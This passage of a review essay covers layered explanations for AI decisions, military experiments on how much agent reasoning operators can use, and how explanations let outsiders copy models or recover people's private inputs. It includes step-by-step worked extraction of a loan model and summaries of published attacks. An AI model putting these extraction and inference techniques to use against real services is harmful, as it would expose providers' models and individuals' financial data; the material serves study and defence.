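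Progressive disclosure would predict this result, but it rests on about eight people per group, and the project page gives no scores or statistical tests. According to the page, participants preferred summaries because they felt comfortable, whereas Anik and Bunt report a preference for detail. Until a larger experiment repeats the comparison, progressive disclosure is better treated as a promising idea for people who must evaluate a system than as a rule for every explanation.

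Muralidhar (2025), in *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design*, tried the approach on prototypes for two commercial products. Thirty people took part in a study based on Notion.ai, a text editor with a language model, and 50 in one based on Docus.ai, which supports medical diagnosis. Muralidhar also interviewed doctors and medical students about the medical prototypes. She concluded from their feedback that explanations should appear gradually, in small pieces and in a carefully chosen order. The feedback shows what people like in a prototype, but the *To Trust or to Think* results are a reason not to assume that it helps them make better decisions. Muralidhar also found reasons to limit the information users can open. Too much information about the text editor could let users game it, and specific information about an ailment could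 put a patient at risk.

### Layers that nobody opens

Putting information in a deeper layer does not inform people if nobody opens it. An organisation could put its most awkward facts behind a link, count them as disclosed, and expect few people to find them. The ICO's guidance on explaining AI decisions, produced with the Alan Turing Institute and now under review, leaves some room for this because the organisation judges which explanations matter most and which can go behind a link.

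None of these studies shows how often people open an optional layer in ordinary use. Springer's advisers had an interviewer beside them, and the 53 people in the timing study had no choice about seeing the colours. The main results from Buçinca and colleagues group together everyone who had a cognitive forcing design, whether or not they clicked. People probably open optional layers rarely, since they often skim even the explanations already on their screens.

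Even a reliable opening rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them because of a wrong input, and 100 of the 1,000 open the list of inputs, a rate of 10%. If those 100 are a random selection, they will include about five of the 50 people with wrong inputs. If they instead include 40 of the 50, who looked because the refusal surprised them, most of the mistakes can come to light. To tell these two cases apart, the lender would have to check a random sample of refusals for wrong inputs and see whether the people affected had opened the list.

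Unopened layers may still help an auditor later, but they don't help a person who acts today on a misleading first layer. The usual remedy is to show her the most important warnings without waiting for a click. This solves part of the problem, though the evidence on such warnings is mixed. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, a message about the unusual mix of rooms helped people correct the model's estimate. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain made no significant difference. The results may differ because people could learn what to check from the apartment message but not from the confidence figure, although the experiments differed in many other ways. If so, a lender with no income on record should tell the applicant that it is missing and ask for it, since a statement that the model is 62% confident would give her nothing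 to correct.

A pushed warning also works only if software can detect the problem. Software can easily flag a missing income, but the second applicant's record contained an average income, which doesn't look wrong to anyone but him, because only he knows that he earns more. The lender cannot rely on a warning or a click to catch this kind of error, so it should show the income it used in the first layer, next to the decision.

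## How much detail operators can use under time pressure

An operator supervising a group of unmanned vehicles may have a few seconds to accept or reject a change of route while also answering messages and watching camera feeds. She can't study an explanation at home and open further layers when she likes, as a refused loan applicant can. She may approve a bad plan if she reads too little, or miss something on the cameras if she reads too much. Most experiments on this problem come from military research, and many build on one model of what an operator needs to know about an agent (software that chooses its own actions).

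### Three levels of information

Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed the model at the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). It is based on a theory of situation awareness, which roughly means knowing what is going on around you. In that theory, a person perceives the things around her, understands what they mean together, and predicts what will happen next. The model has a matching level of information about an agent for each step. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers its predicted outcomes, including the chance of success. Chen and colleagues include uncertainty in level 3, though some designs treat it as a separate addition.

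The messages below are invented, but a convoy commander might receive something like them.

| Level | What the operator learns | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent proposes | "Convoy on Route A. Recommend changing to Route B." |
| 2 | Why it proposes this | "Possible roadside bomb on Route A." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen | "Route B adds 6 minutes. Chance of safe arrival: 95% on Route B, 80% on Route A." |
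| 3, with uncertainty | How firm the forecast is | "The figure for Route A could be anywhere from 60% to 95%, because the bomb report is 6 hours old." |

Chen and colleagues point out that an operator may not need every level. When time is short, the proposed action (level 1) and its likely outcome (level 3) may be enough without the reasoning (level 2). An interface that put the forecast after the reasoning would make her read about the bomb before she learned that Route B was safer, so the level numbers are a poor guide to what belongs in the first layer.

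Chen and colleagues expect a good transparency display to make people trust an agent less if it is unreliable. An experiment therefore has to count how often people accept wrong suggestions and how often they reject right ones, which trust ratings do not measure.

### The convoy experiments

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) counted both in two experiments with a simulated convoy. Sixty people, recruited through a university, completed each experiment. They guided three vehicles through three missions of about half an hour while looking for threats on camera feeds and answering questions from a simulated command post. Whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard, an agent called RoboLeader suggested another route. Each person received 18 suggestions, six of them wrong. Messages from the command post contained the information needed to recognise the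 wrong ones.

The researchers varied only how much of its reasoning RoboLeader gave, so every version concerned level 2 of the model and none included a forecast. One group of 20 received the suggestion with no reason. A second group also received the reason, such as a possible bomb. A third received the reason and the number of hours since the hazard was reported.

In experiment 1, the map showed hazards on the planned route only, and the researchers told people that the alternative was at least as safe. In experiment 2, the map showed hazards on both routes, so RoboLeader gave longer reasons, listing each hazard and the weight RoboLeader gave it (high, medium or low).

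| Version of the message | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no reason | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.10 |
| Experiment 1: reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.70 |
| Experiment 1: reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.70 |
| Experiment 2: no reason | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.20 |
| Experiment 2: reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.30 |
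| Experiment 2: reasons and ages of reports | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.40 |

These are averages per person from separate tables, and they do not add up exactly.

In experiment 1, people who saw suggestions without a reason accepted 54% of the wrong ones. Those who saw a reason accepted 19%, and those who saw both a reason and the age of the report accepted 44%. The group with only a reason did significantly better than the group without one (p = 0.001) and the group that also saw ages (p = 0.016). Eight people accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of them were in the group without a reason. Everyone could have judged each suggestion from the map and the messages from command, so the reason probably helped by pointing people to the fact they should check.

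The reason that showing the age of the report undid most of this benefit is less clear. Wright and colleagues had predicted that more detail would overload people, but overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, and the group shown ages reported less time pressure than the group given only a reason (46 against 62 on a scale of 100). The researchers later attributed the result to the age being ambiguous. They had told people what it meant but not how to use it, and someone unsure what to make of a six-hour-old report may have deferred to RoboLeader. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of more detail from the effect of ambiguity, because the only detail it added was ambiguous. The last message in the invented example avoids this problem by stating how the age affects the forecast, but these experiments did not test a message like that.

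The people who accepted the fewest wrong suggestions also liked the system least. In experiment 1, the group shown only a reason rated RoboLeader's usability at 41 out of 56 on average, compared with 47 for the group shown no reason and 46 for the group shown ages. It also trusted RoboLeader significantly less than the group shown ages did. Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment showed a similar pattern.

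In experiment 2, which used a fuller map, the reasons made no significant difference to the number of wrong suggestions people accepted. Without any reason, people accepted 1.00 wrong suggestions on average, compared with 3.25 in experiment 1. Either a reason or a fuller map reduced the number to about one, and combining them made little further difference.

Wright and colleagues conclude that telling operators more about their surroundings may offset the harm done by unhelpful detail. Their figures support this only if wrong acceptances are the only errors that matter. In experiment 2, people who were given no reason for the suggestions rejected 31% of the correct ones, compared with 7% in experiment 1. All three groups in experiment 2 made fewer correct decisions than any group in experiment 1. They averaged just over 13, while someone who accepted every suggestion would have made 12. The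 fuller map made people more willing to overrule RoboLeader but not better at knowing when to do so. This may be partly because the choice was harder, since people had to weigh the hazards on two routes.

The extra detail also interfered with monitoring the cameras. In experiment 2, the group that saw ages spotted significantly fewer threats than the other groups. People with a smaller working memory, which Wright and colleagues tested beforehand, accepted more of the wrong suggestions. The right amount of detail may therefore vary between operators doing the same job.

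The time pressure in these experiments was fairly mild. People had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, after which the simulation paused until they had decided. They took about 8 seconds per decision in experiment 1 and 11 to 13 seconds in experiment 2. They had several tasks competing for their attention, but no deadline for choosing a route. A real convoy would keep moving while its commander read, so the experiments probably understate the disadvantage of a long message.

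### Choosing plans and watching a robot

Chen and colleagues were also helping to design displays for IMPACT, a planner that coordinates several unmanned vehicles, and for a small ground robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. Experiments on these two kinds of task have given different results about how much detail operators can use.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews two experiments on the planning task. Participants directed air, land and sea vehicles to defend a base, and judged plans that an agent had drawn up from the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities. The simplest display showed the basic plan, and fuller ones added the agent's reasoning, then its forecasts and their uncertainty. Participants judged the plans more accurately when they saw more. They also took longer to respond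 in one experiment, but the other found no clear difference. Neither found that workload rose. Forecasts and uncertainty did not have the effect that the ages of reports had with the convoy, perhaps because they bear directly on which plan to choose.

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) found much less effect in its experiment on the squad robot. In it, 45 college students watched an icon of the robot move along a set path and answered questions about what it was doing. One group saw the robot's current status. A second also saw the areas that helped or hindered it, which represented its reasoning, and a third saw its projected status and uncertainty as well. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they answered or in their workload. Trust rose over the session only in the second group.

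Boyce and colleagues nevertheless say that the study demonstrates the potential of such displays to improve situation awareness. Its results neither support this claim nor rule it out. Wright and colleagues calculated that 60 people in three groups gave them an 83% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect, so a study of 45 could easily miss a smaller one. The rise in trust is not evidence in the display's favour either. The students never had to accept a suggestion or take control, so the study could not show whether the extra trust would have led them to better decisions.

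In their review, Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments published from 2000 to the start of 2021 in fields where mistakes can be dangerous. They found 17 that met their criteria and grouped them by what the participants had to do.

| Participants' task | Experiments | Effect of showing more about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the agent's proposals | 6 | Usually better at telling right proposals from wrong ones; no added workload; mixed effects on speed |
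| Supervise the agent and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly better performance, with equal or lower workload, but with exceptions |
| Only monitor the agent | 6 | No clear pattern |

Only two of the 17 experiments found that workload increased. This is encouraging, but the review compares the direction of results without estimating the size of the benefit, because some experiments gave few or no statistics. It also excluded technical reports, including both Army reports by Wright and Boyce. Twelve of the experiments used people without expertise in the job, mostly students and members of the public, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

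### Why the results differ

Much of the variation comes from the task. An operator who has to accept or reject a plan can use a reason immediately, and the researcher can count how often she decides correctly. Operators who only monitor have nothing to decide, and most of the monitoring experiments did not measure performance. An unclear result for monitoring is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the information may have been useless or the participants may have had no use for it in the laboratory.

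Where the information appears can also matter. In three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, which the review describes, licensed operators ran a simulated nuclear plant. In the first two, displays showed the automation's activity beside the component concerned. Operators reported less workload, responded faster when something went wrong, and noticed more faults. In the third, an agent ran the whole plant, and two separate displays described its activities. Workload stayed the same, and operators noticed fewer faults and made fewer checks. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant, and that operators struggled to watch the plant and the agent at once. Because the type of automation changed along with the displays, the experiments cannot show which mattered more. Still, they give designers reason not to assume that operators will have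 attention to spare for an added panel of explanations.

The kind of information also matters, because a display can cover all three levels of the model without including anything the operator needs. One experiment in the review compared a robot that reported an obstacle and the turn it was making with one that also said the turn was meant to avoid a collision. The addition did not improve people's awareness of the situation, presumably because they could work out the reason for themselves. In the nuclear plant, by contrast, operators reported better awareness when spoken messages included why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

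Researchers also disagree about how to measure awareness and workload. A study of helicopter crews working with drones measured situation awareness in two ways. Participants' scores on factual questions about the situation improved, but their ratings of their own awareness did not. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness.

Workload is at least as hard to measure. In one of the two experiments where it rose, eye tracking showed that people looked at the display for longer at a time when it showed more information. Wright and colleagues note that a long look can mean either hard thinking or daydreaming. The other experiment used a questionnaire, and most of the increase came from the question about physical effort, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. Questionnaires can also miss harm to performance. In the second convoy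 experiment, ratings of overall workload did not rise with the amount of detail, yet the group that saw the most detail spotted the fewest threats. A finding that detail adds no workload is more convincing if performance on other tasks did not decline either.

### From simulated vehicles to current AI agents

In the convoy experiments, as in the supervision of current AI agents, a person approves or rejects what the software proposes while other work competes for her attention. However, RoboLeader's messages were only a line or two long and always had the same form. When a suggestion was wrong, it was still based on the stated hazard, and a message from command could show that the hazard had cleared. An agent that runs on a language model can produce paragraphs of reasons, which may be convincing even if they did not determine its choice. The operator may have no independent source to check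 them against, and longer explanations did not help people spot wrong answers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. The benefit of a reason in experiment 1 should therefore carry over best to agents whose stated reasons are accurate, short and easy to check.

RoboLeader also made mistakes far more often than would be acceptable in a working system. Two of its six suggestions in each half-hour mission were wrong, which gave people reason to stay alert. At the same pace, an agent that was wrong once in 100 suggestions would make one mistake about every eight hours. Van de Merwe and colleagues write that as automation becomes more reliable, its supervisor becomes less likely to notice when to step in. An operator might therefore accept a larger share of a reliable agent's mistakes than people accepted of RoboLeader's, even though the reliable agent would make far fewer.

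These experiments favour showing a hurried operator a first layer with the proposed action, its likely outcome and one reason she can check. A report's age belongs there only if the message also includes how it affects the advice; otherwise it can wait until she asks. An organisation could test such a display on its own operators by adding known mistakes to simulated work. It would need to count the wrong proposals they accept, the right ones they reject, and what they miss elsewhere while reading.

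## How explanations help an outsider copy a model

An explanation that is too long for a hurried operator can still be useful to an outsider who wants to copy the model, because he can process it with software. He starts by sending the system queries, which are inputs he has collected or made up. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe a loop in which the outsider records the answers, trains a surrogate model to reproduce them, and uses what he has learned to choose more informative queries. The finished surrogate may save him the provider's fees or let him sell a rival service. He can also use it to look for inputs that defeat the original without the owner noticing his search.

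A rival service needs a copy that is usually right, but someone who practises on a copy before trying the original needs it to make the same mistakes. That person cares more about fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original agree. High fidelity can mean little when one answer is very common. If a lender's model refuses 90% of applicants, a copy that refuses everyone has 90% fidelity.

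The query budget is the number of queries the outsider can make before the cost, a limit on his account or a suspicious provider stops him. Explanations mostly help him by making each query tell him more. To measure how much they help, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 attacks that use explanations, define marginal leakage:

marginal leakage = success with answers and explanations − success with answers alone

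Both attacks must have the same target, budget and prior knowledge. Success can mean fidelity at a fixed budget or the number of queries saved in reaching a fixed fidelity.

### Copying the loan model

Suppose the outsider knows that the invented lender's model is a weighted sum of four inputs plus a constant, and that he can submit made-up applications. He needs to find the four weights and the constant. If the lender returns exact scores, five queries are enough to find them.

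| Made-up applicant | Score returned | What the outsider works out |
|---|---|---|
| All four inputs average | −0.2 | Constant: −0.2 |
| Income 1.0, the rest average | 0.6 | Weight of income: 0.8 |
| Credit utilisation 1.0, the rest average | −1.4 | Weight of credit utilisation: −1.2 |
| Late payments 1.0, the rest average | −0.8 | Weight of late payments: −0.6 |
| Length of history 1.0, the rest average | 0.1 | Weight of length of history: 0.3 |

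Each score gives him one equation. Any five applications would do, provided that none of the equations follows from the others.

If the lender says only "approved" or "refused", the outsider can change one input at a time to find the value where the decision changes. When the other inputs are average, for example, approval begins at an income of 0.25. Each answer halves the search range, so eight answers narrow a range of two standard deviations to less than 0.01. He needs one such point for each input, and about 32 answers give him a close approximation of the rule.

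An input gradient gives him the weights directly. The score rises by 0.8 for each unit of income and changes by −1.2, −0.6 and 0.3 for each unit of the other inputs, so the gradient is the same list of weights for every applicant. If the reply also includes the score, he can work out the constant and copy the whole model with one query. Converting the score into a probability, as logistic regression does, adds little work for him. The applicant's score of −1.75 becomes a probability of about 15%, and the gradient shrinks to 0.126 times the weights. He can calculate that factor from the probability and divide by it.

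A full feature attribution can reveal just as much. The applicant's contributions were 0.40, −1.20, −0.60 and −0.15, and an outsider who had submitted her details would know the inputs were 0.5, 1.0, 1.0 and −0.5. Dividing each contribution by its input gives the four weights. This method fails only when an input is exactly average, because its contribution is then zero whatever its weight.

The nearest counterfactual takes one more step. In ordinary straight-line distance, the shortest route from a refusal to the boundary follows the weights, since that is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The applicant needs 1.75 more points, and the squares of the weights add up to 2.53, so her nearest counterfactual changes her inputs by

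(1.75 ÷ 2.53) × (0.8, −1.2, −0.6, 0.3) = (0.55, −0.83, −0.42, 0.21)

The outsider sees only the right-hand side, but its numbers are in the same proportion as the weights. He also knows that the counterfactual lies on the boundary, which gives him the threshold. His copy approves an applicant when

0.55 × income − 0.83 × credit utilisation − 0.42 × late payments + 0.21 × length of history ≥ 0.14

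This is the lender's rule with every number multiplied by about 0.69. The copy can't reproduce the lender's scores, but apart from rounding it makes the same decision about every applicant.

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one exact counterfactual is enough to copy any linear model, including logistic regression, when the distance measure is smooth. With other measures, the number of queries needed can rise to one more than the number of inputs, which means five queries for the loan model's four inputs. One such measure adds up the sizes of the changes. Under it, the applicant's nearest counterfactual would change only her credit utilisation, from 1.0 to −0.46. The outsider would learn that credit utilisation has the largest weight and would have one point on the boundary, but he would not learn the other three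 weights. The applicant would also find one change easier to follow than four at once.

Otto and colleagues also consider robust counterfactuals, which lie far enough inside the approved region that a small change would not reverse the decision. With a smooth distance, an outsider can extract the model from one robust counterfactual and one ordinary query. Without one, extracting the loan model takes up to five of each.

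The proof assumes that inputs can take any value, but a real applicant can only have a whole number of late payments, so a reduction of 0.42 standard deviations may be impossible. The outsider also has to know how the lender measures distance. If the lender measured it in standard deviations and the outsider sees pounds, he needs to know the standard deviations to convert between the two.

The two-reason list reveals far less. It puts credit utilisation ahead of late payments for an applicant with 1.0 on both, so the outsider learns that credit utilisation has the larger weight, but not how much larger. If he repeated the query with more late payments each time, the order would change at 2.0, and he would learn that the weight on credit utilisation is twice the weight on late payments. A ranked list therefore reveals the weights slowly, and mostly to someone who can make many queries.

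How much extra information an explanation leaks also depends on what the lender already returns. An exact counterfactual replaces about 32 queries if the lender otherwise returns just a yes or no, but only five if it returns scores. An outsider who can make those five queries anyway learns nothing more from the explanation.

### Attacks that use gradients

The best-known experiments with gradients are several years old, and their targets were small by present standards. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) copied networks that classify images. Their simplest target worked much like the loan model, with a weight for each of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit. They needed only one gradient and one prediction to identify it, whereas they would have needed 784 predictions without the gradient.

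Larger networks have no such shortcut, so the researchers trained each copy to match both the original's predictions and its gradients. For a small convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in an image, the copy reached 95% accuracy on the MNIST digits after 10 gradient queries. A copy trained on predictions alone needed 1,000 queries. Accuracy here is the share of digits the copy recognised correctly, not its fidelity to the original. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the same kind of network needed 100 gradient queries or 10,000 prediction queries. For two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, using gradients reduced the number of queries by only a factor of ten.

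Gradients reduce the number of queries an outsider needs by more than they reduce the information needed, because each gradient contains a number for every pixel. That doesn't help a provider that limits or charges for queries, since it counts each gradient as a single reply. Smoothing the gradients by averaging them over slightly altered images, as some saliency maps do, made the copies practically no worse.

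Milli and colleagues also proved that gradients can reveal a two-layer network exactly, under some assumptions about its weights. Each hidden unit switches on or off at a flat boundary. Between these boundaries the network is linear, so its gradient is constant. The attacker queries points along a straight line through the input space and narrows down where the gradient jumps. Each jump reveals the weights of the unit that switched, apart from their sign, and a few more predictions settle the signs. The number of queries grows only slightly faster than the number of hidden units and doesn't depend on how many inputs the network has.

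In most of these experiments the attacker had suitable images to send. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) studies an attacker who has none. He trains a second network to invent images on which his copy and the original disagree, since the copy learns most from those. To improve these images, he needs to know how the original's output changes with each pixel. Without explanations he has to estimate this by sending slightly altered images, but a gradient explanation gives him the exact values.

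The original model was 95.5% accurate on CIFAR-10. After 20 million queries, the copy made with gradients reached 92.3% and the copy made without them 80.6%. Gradients added nearly 12 points in this comparison, but they would have added only about 4 against the 88.1% that the inventors of the attack without gradients had reported for it. Miura and colleagues also restarted any run in which the copy was still below 40% accuracy halfway through, so their averages leave out some failures. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, both copies reached 92.5% after 2 million queries, so the gradients made no difference.

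Oksuz and colleagues give slightly different figures for the same attack. They report that on CIFAR-10, the copy made with gradients needed 2.5 million queries to reach the accuracy that the copy made without them reached after 20 million. They point out that an attack needing this many queries does not show that every service offering gradient explanations is easy to copy.

### Attacks that use counterfactuals

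A lender is more likely to offer applicants a counterfactual than a gradient. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) tested how an outsider could use counterfactuals to copy a model. The attacker submits a batch of invented or collected profiles, records the decision and one counterfactual for each, and trains a surrogate model on both. Each query therefore provides two training examples, one on each side of the decision boundary.

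The targets were small neural networks. The table shows the fidelity of the copies for one of them, which used American census records (the Adult dataset) to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

| What the outsider knows about the training data | Queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| How the features vary and go together | 1,000, with counterfactuals | 94–95% |
| How each feature varies on its own | 1,000, with counterfactuals | about 93% |
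| Neither | 1,000, with counterfactuals | 84–86% |
| How the features vary and go together | 8,059, without counterfactuals | 81% |

An outsider with the most knowledge needed 100 queries to reach about 89% fidelity. Knowing the design of the original network made little difference. Asking for several different counterfactuals per query raised fidelity further, but variety also makes counterfactuals useful to people choosing what to change.

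The last row of the table may overstate the benefit of counterfactuals, because the copy made without them may be a poor standard of comparison. It predicted people's actual incomes correctly 76% of the time. About three-quarters of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, so a copy could score about the same by predicting that everyone does. The comparison is also unstable on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal offenders. The copy made without counterfactuals had a fidelity of 71% with one network design and 85% with another. The copies made with counterfactuals scored about 93% both times, so their advantage was about 22 points with the first design and about 8 with the second.

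Trained surrogates like these remain approximations. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to copy decision trees and random forests (models that combine many trees) exactly. A tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so it divides the possible inputs into boxes and gives every input in a box the same answer. The attacker starts with the whole space and asks for the counterfactual nearest its centre. In one of the paper's examples, both features run from 0 to 1, the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4). The second feature must have a threshold at 0.4, so the attacker splits the space there. The attacker repeats this within each part until the part contains no counterfactual, which proves that every input in it receives the same answer.

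When he finishes, the copy agrees with the original on every possible input. Khouna and colleagues report that this took orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an older exact attack on decision trees. PathFinding uses no counterfactuals, but it requires each reply to identify the part of the tree it came from. The number of queries can still grow quickly. In the worst case, 20 thresholds take on the order of 100 queries if they are spread evenly over two features, and 1,000 if they are spread evenly over five.

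The attack requires an unusual service, one that returns the nearest counterfactual within any region the attacker chooses. The standard advice given to a refused applicant doesn't allow this. A tool that lets people fix some details and limit how far others may change would come closer to allowing it.

An attacker who calculates the model's decision boundary needs counterfactuals that lie exactly on it, but one who trains a surrogate may learn more from varied counterfactuals. When Khouna and colleagues tried the older method of training a surrogate, counterfactuals from a rough search gave better copies than the nearest ones, probably because they were more varied.

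### Attacks that use attributions

Even when an attribution doesn't reveal a model's weights, it can help an outsider choose which queries to send. AUTOLYCUS, an attack that Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday published in 2024, uses LIME or SHAP to find the features that matter most near a given case. It changes those features to reach the decision boundary, then trains a surrogate on the model's answers. According to their 2026 review, 100 queries produced a very similar copy of a logistic regression trained on breast cancer records. The attack did badly on images when the explanation scored single pixels, and it needed more varied starting data to copy complex trees. The review doesn't show how many queries the explanations saved on the cancer model, because the earlier attack needed for comparison has no reported query count for that dataset.

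In other attacks, the surrogate learns to reproduce the original model's explanations as well as its answers. Oksuz and colleagues consider one of these, DTMEA, a relatively clean measure of how much extra information explanations leak, because it compares the same design with and without explanations. Explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 points on MNIST and up to 9.25 on CIFAR-10. The gain on MNIST may be small only because digits are easy to learn from answers alone.

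### When extraction works

Extraction works best on simple models. A linear model can be copied from one gradient, whereas gradients cut the number of queries by only a factor of ten for the deeper image networks. A large random forest can be easier to copy than one would expect from its size, because many of its trees repeat one another. Khouna and colleagues found that the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest. The ease of copying simple models is a problem for lenders, whose regulators favour models that people can understand.

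The explanation also has to contain the information the attack needs. The one-query attack on a linear model needs an exact gradient or the nearest counterfactual under a known distance. Oksuz and colleagues report that, for MEGEX, processed gradients such as SmoothGrad worked on easier images but less well on CIFAR-10. Milli and colleagues had found that the same processing made practically no difference, so whether it hinders copying depends on the attack.

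Finally, the outsider needs suitable inputs to send. In the census experiment, fidelity fell by about nine points when the outsider knew nothing about the people in the training data. An exact attack on a linear model or a tree can work without such data, but the outsider must still be able to submit invented cases. A free eligibility checker on a lender's website may allow this, whereas an application that requires proof of identity and income makes each query slow and risky.

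These conditions explain why Oksuz and colleagues decline to rank types of explanation by how dangerous they are. Their review covers work up to August 2026, including 13 studies of extraction. The evidence is mostly about tabular data and images, with far less on text and language models. An attacker may also be able to work out explanations from the model's answers, so switching off the model's explanations does not necessarily stop the attack.

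### Why the results cannot be ranked

The gradient and counterfactual results measure different things, so their query counts can't be compared directly. Ten gradient queries gave 95% accuracy at recognising MNIST digits, while 1,000 counterfactual queries gave about 93% agreement with a model of incomes on the census data. The targets, the data and the attackers' prior knowledge also differ, and neither result shows how the other method would have done on the same model.

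Even fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it. A copy can match the original on typical applicants but miss a branch of the tree that applies only to unusual ones. To check for this, Khouna and colleagues also tested their copies on 3,000 inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space. This is a harder test of whether a copy is exact, though a thief who serves ordinary customers may care more about typical cases.

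Query counts are hard to compare across studies either way, because one reply may contain a yes or no, a gradient with hundreds of numbers, or several counterfactuals. The provider may also have to run its model many times to produce a single LIME or SHAP explanation, and some studies count only the request. The number of requests matters for detecting copying, while the number of runs matters for computing costs.

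Many studies change the attack method, the surrogate or the outsider's data when they add explanations, so the explanations may account for only part of the improvement. An organisation deciding whether to publish an explanation would learn more from attacking its own model with and without the explanation than from comparing published percentages.

### Personal data in explanation reports

Once the outsider has the loan model's weights, he can use another person's contributions to find that person's inputs. If the applicant shares a report listing her contributions, he divides each one by its weight (0.40 by 0.8 for income, for example) and gets 0.5, 1.0, 1.0 and −0.5. With the lender's averages and standard deviations, he can convert these into her income and payment record.

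Oksuz and colleagues report that Toma and Kikuchi proved that exact Shapley values, which SHAP calculates or approximates, let an attacker recover the inputs to a linear regression without error. For other models, recovery is approximate and depends on the model and the method. The review also describes an attack of this kind that Luo and colleagues tested on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker submits his own records to learn how inputs relate to explanations, then uses what he has learned to infer the inputs behind someone else's explanation. The attack recovered the features that mattered most to the model more reliably than the others.

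This attack works even if the person's record wasn't in the training data, so training methods that stop a model from memorising individuals don't prevent it. The attacker needs the report, which the person may have shared or someone may have intercepted or stolen.

Leaving a sensitive feature out of the model may not protect it. Duddu and Boutet, also cited in the review, inferred race or sex from attributions even when the model had never received that information, because other features were correlated with it. Saliency maps can also leak information because they preserve the layout of the image they explain. Attackers have used them to reconstruct the image better than they could from the prediction alone.

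Explanations can also expose people in the training data. The distance from a record to its counterfactual may indicate whether the model was trained on that record. On one set of home loan data, a test based on this distance correctly identified about 5% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those who were not. In several other settings, it did little better than chance. Some systems create a more direct risk by using a real person's record as the counterfactual, so an applicant who asks what a successful application would look like receives another customer's details.

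The applicant needs to see her recorded income to check it for mistakes, and if a report prints the figure, she can tell that it is private before she passes the report on. A list of contributions looks safer to share, so she may post it in a forum or send it to a broker without realising that her income can be calculated from it.

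## Whether withholding or altering explanations protects the model

If an applicant posts her list of contributions in a forum, strangers can read an explanation that the lender meant only for her, and no limit on the lender's website can stop them. A defence therefore has to match the way the outsider gets the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues found five such ways in the attacks they reviewed, and each calls for different controls.

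| How the outsider gets the explanation | Example at the lender | What closes this path |
|---|---|---|
| The service releases it | He submits made-up applications and collects the reasons | Simpler or altered explanations, and query limits for each verified person |
| He derives it himself | He runs LIME on the lender's answers | Less precise answers, and limits on queries of any kind |
| It leaks from another person's report | An applicant shares her report, or a thief steals it | Logins, encryption, deletion dates and access logs |
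| He has privileged access | A contractor calculates how much each training record influenced a decision | Tight limits on who can reach the model and its training data, auditors included |
| The organisation publishes it for everyone | The lender publishes a short decision tree that imitates its model | Tests before publication, since nobody can recall the file afterwards |

Switching off the explanation page closes only the first path. In one attack on image classifiers described by Oksuz and colleagues, an attacker who derived the explanations himself kept part of the advantage. Publishing a simplified model is also risky. Naretto and colleagues, also cited in the review, found that such a model can reveal more about who was in the training data than the original does.

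### Withholding part of an explanation

AUTOLYCUS, the attack that uses LIME or SHAP to choose its queries, can copy some models well, but its published results don't show which part of the explanation helps. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separately tested the ranking of features by importance and the bin edges, which are specific to LIME. By default, LIME sorts each numerical feature into four ranges, or bins, before explaining a decision. It might report that an income between £24,000 and £31,000 counted against an applicant, where those two figures are the edges of a bin.

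The researchers used six public datasets, covering crops, incomes, breast tumours, nursery applications, mushrooms and handwritten digits. They attacked five types of model on each dataset: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. This gave 30 combinations. The attacker had 1,000 queries, or 100 for the small tumour dataset. For the main comparisons, the researchers retrained each model on ten different splits of the data.

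AUTOLYCUS creates new queries by changing the three top-ranked features. When Magara and colleagues chose three features at random instead, fidelity hardly changed. On average, it was 0.16 percentage points higher than with SHAP's ranking and 0.64 points higher than with LIME's, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Compared with random selection, SHAP's ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points with a decision tree on the mushroom data but lowered it by 11.2 points with logistic regression on the same data.

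Bin edges mattered more. AUTOLYCUS uses them to place a query just outside the current range. Magara and colleagues compared this with stepping the same distance from the feature's current value, and found that using the edges raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by 41 points for logistic regression on the crop data.

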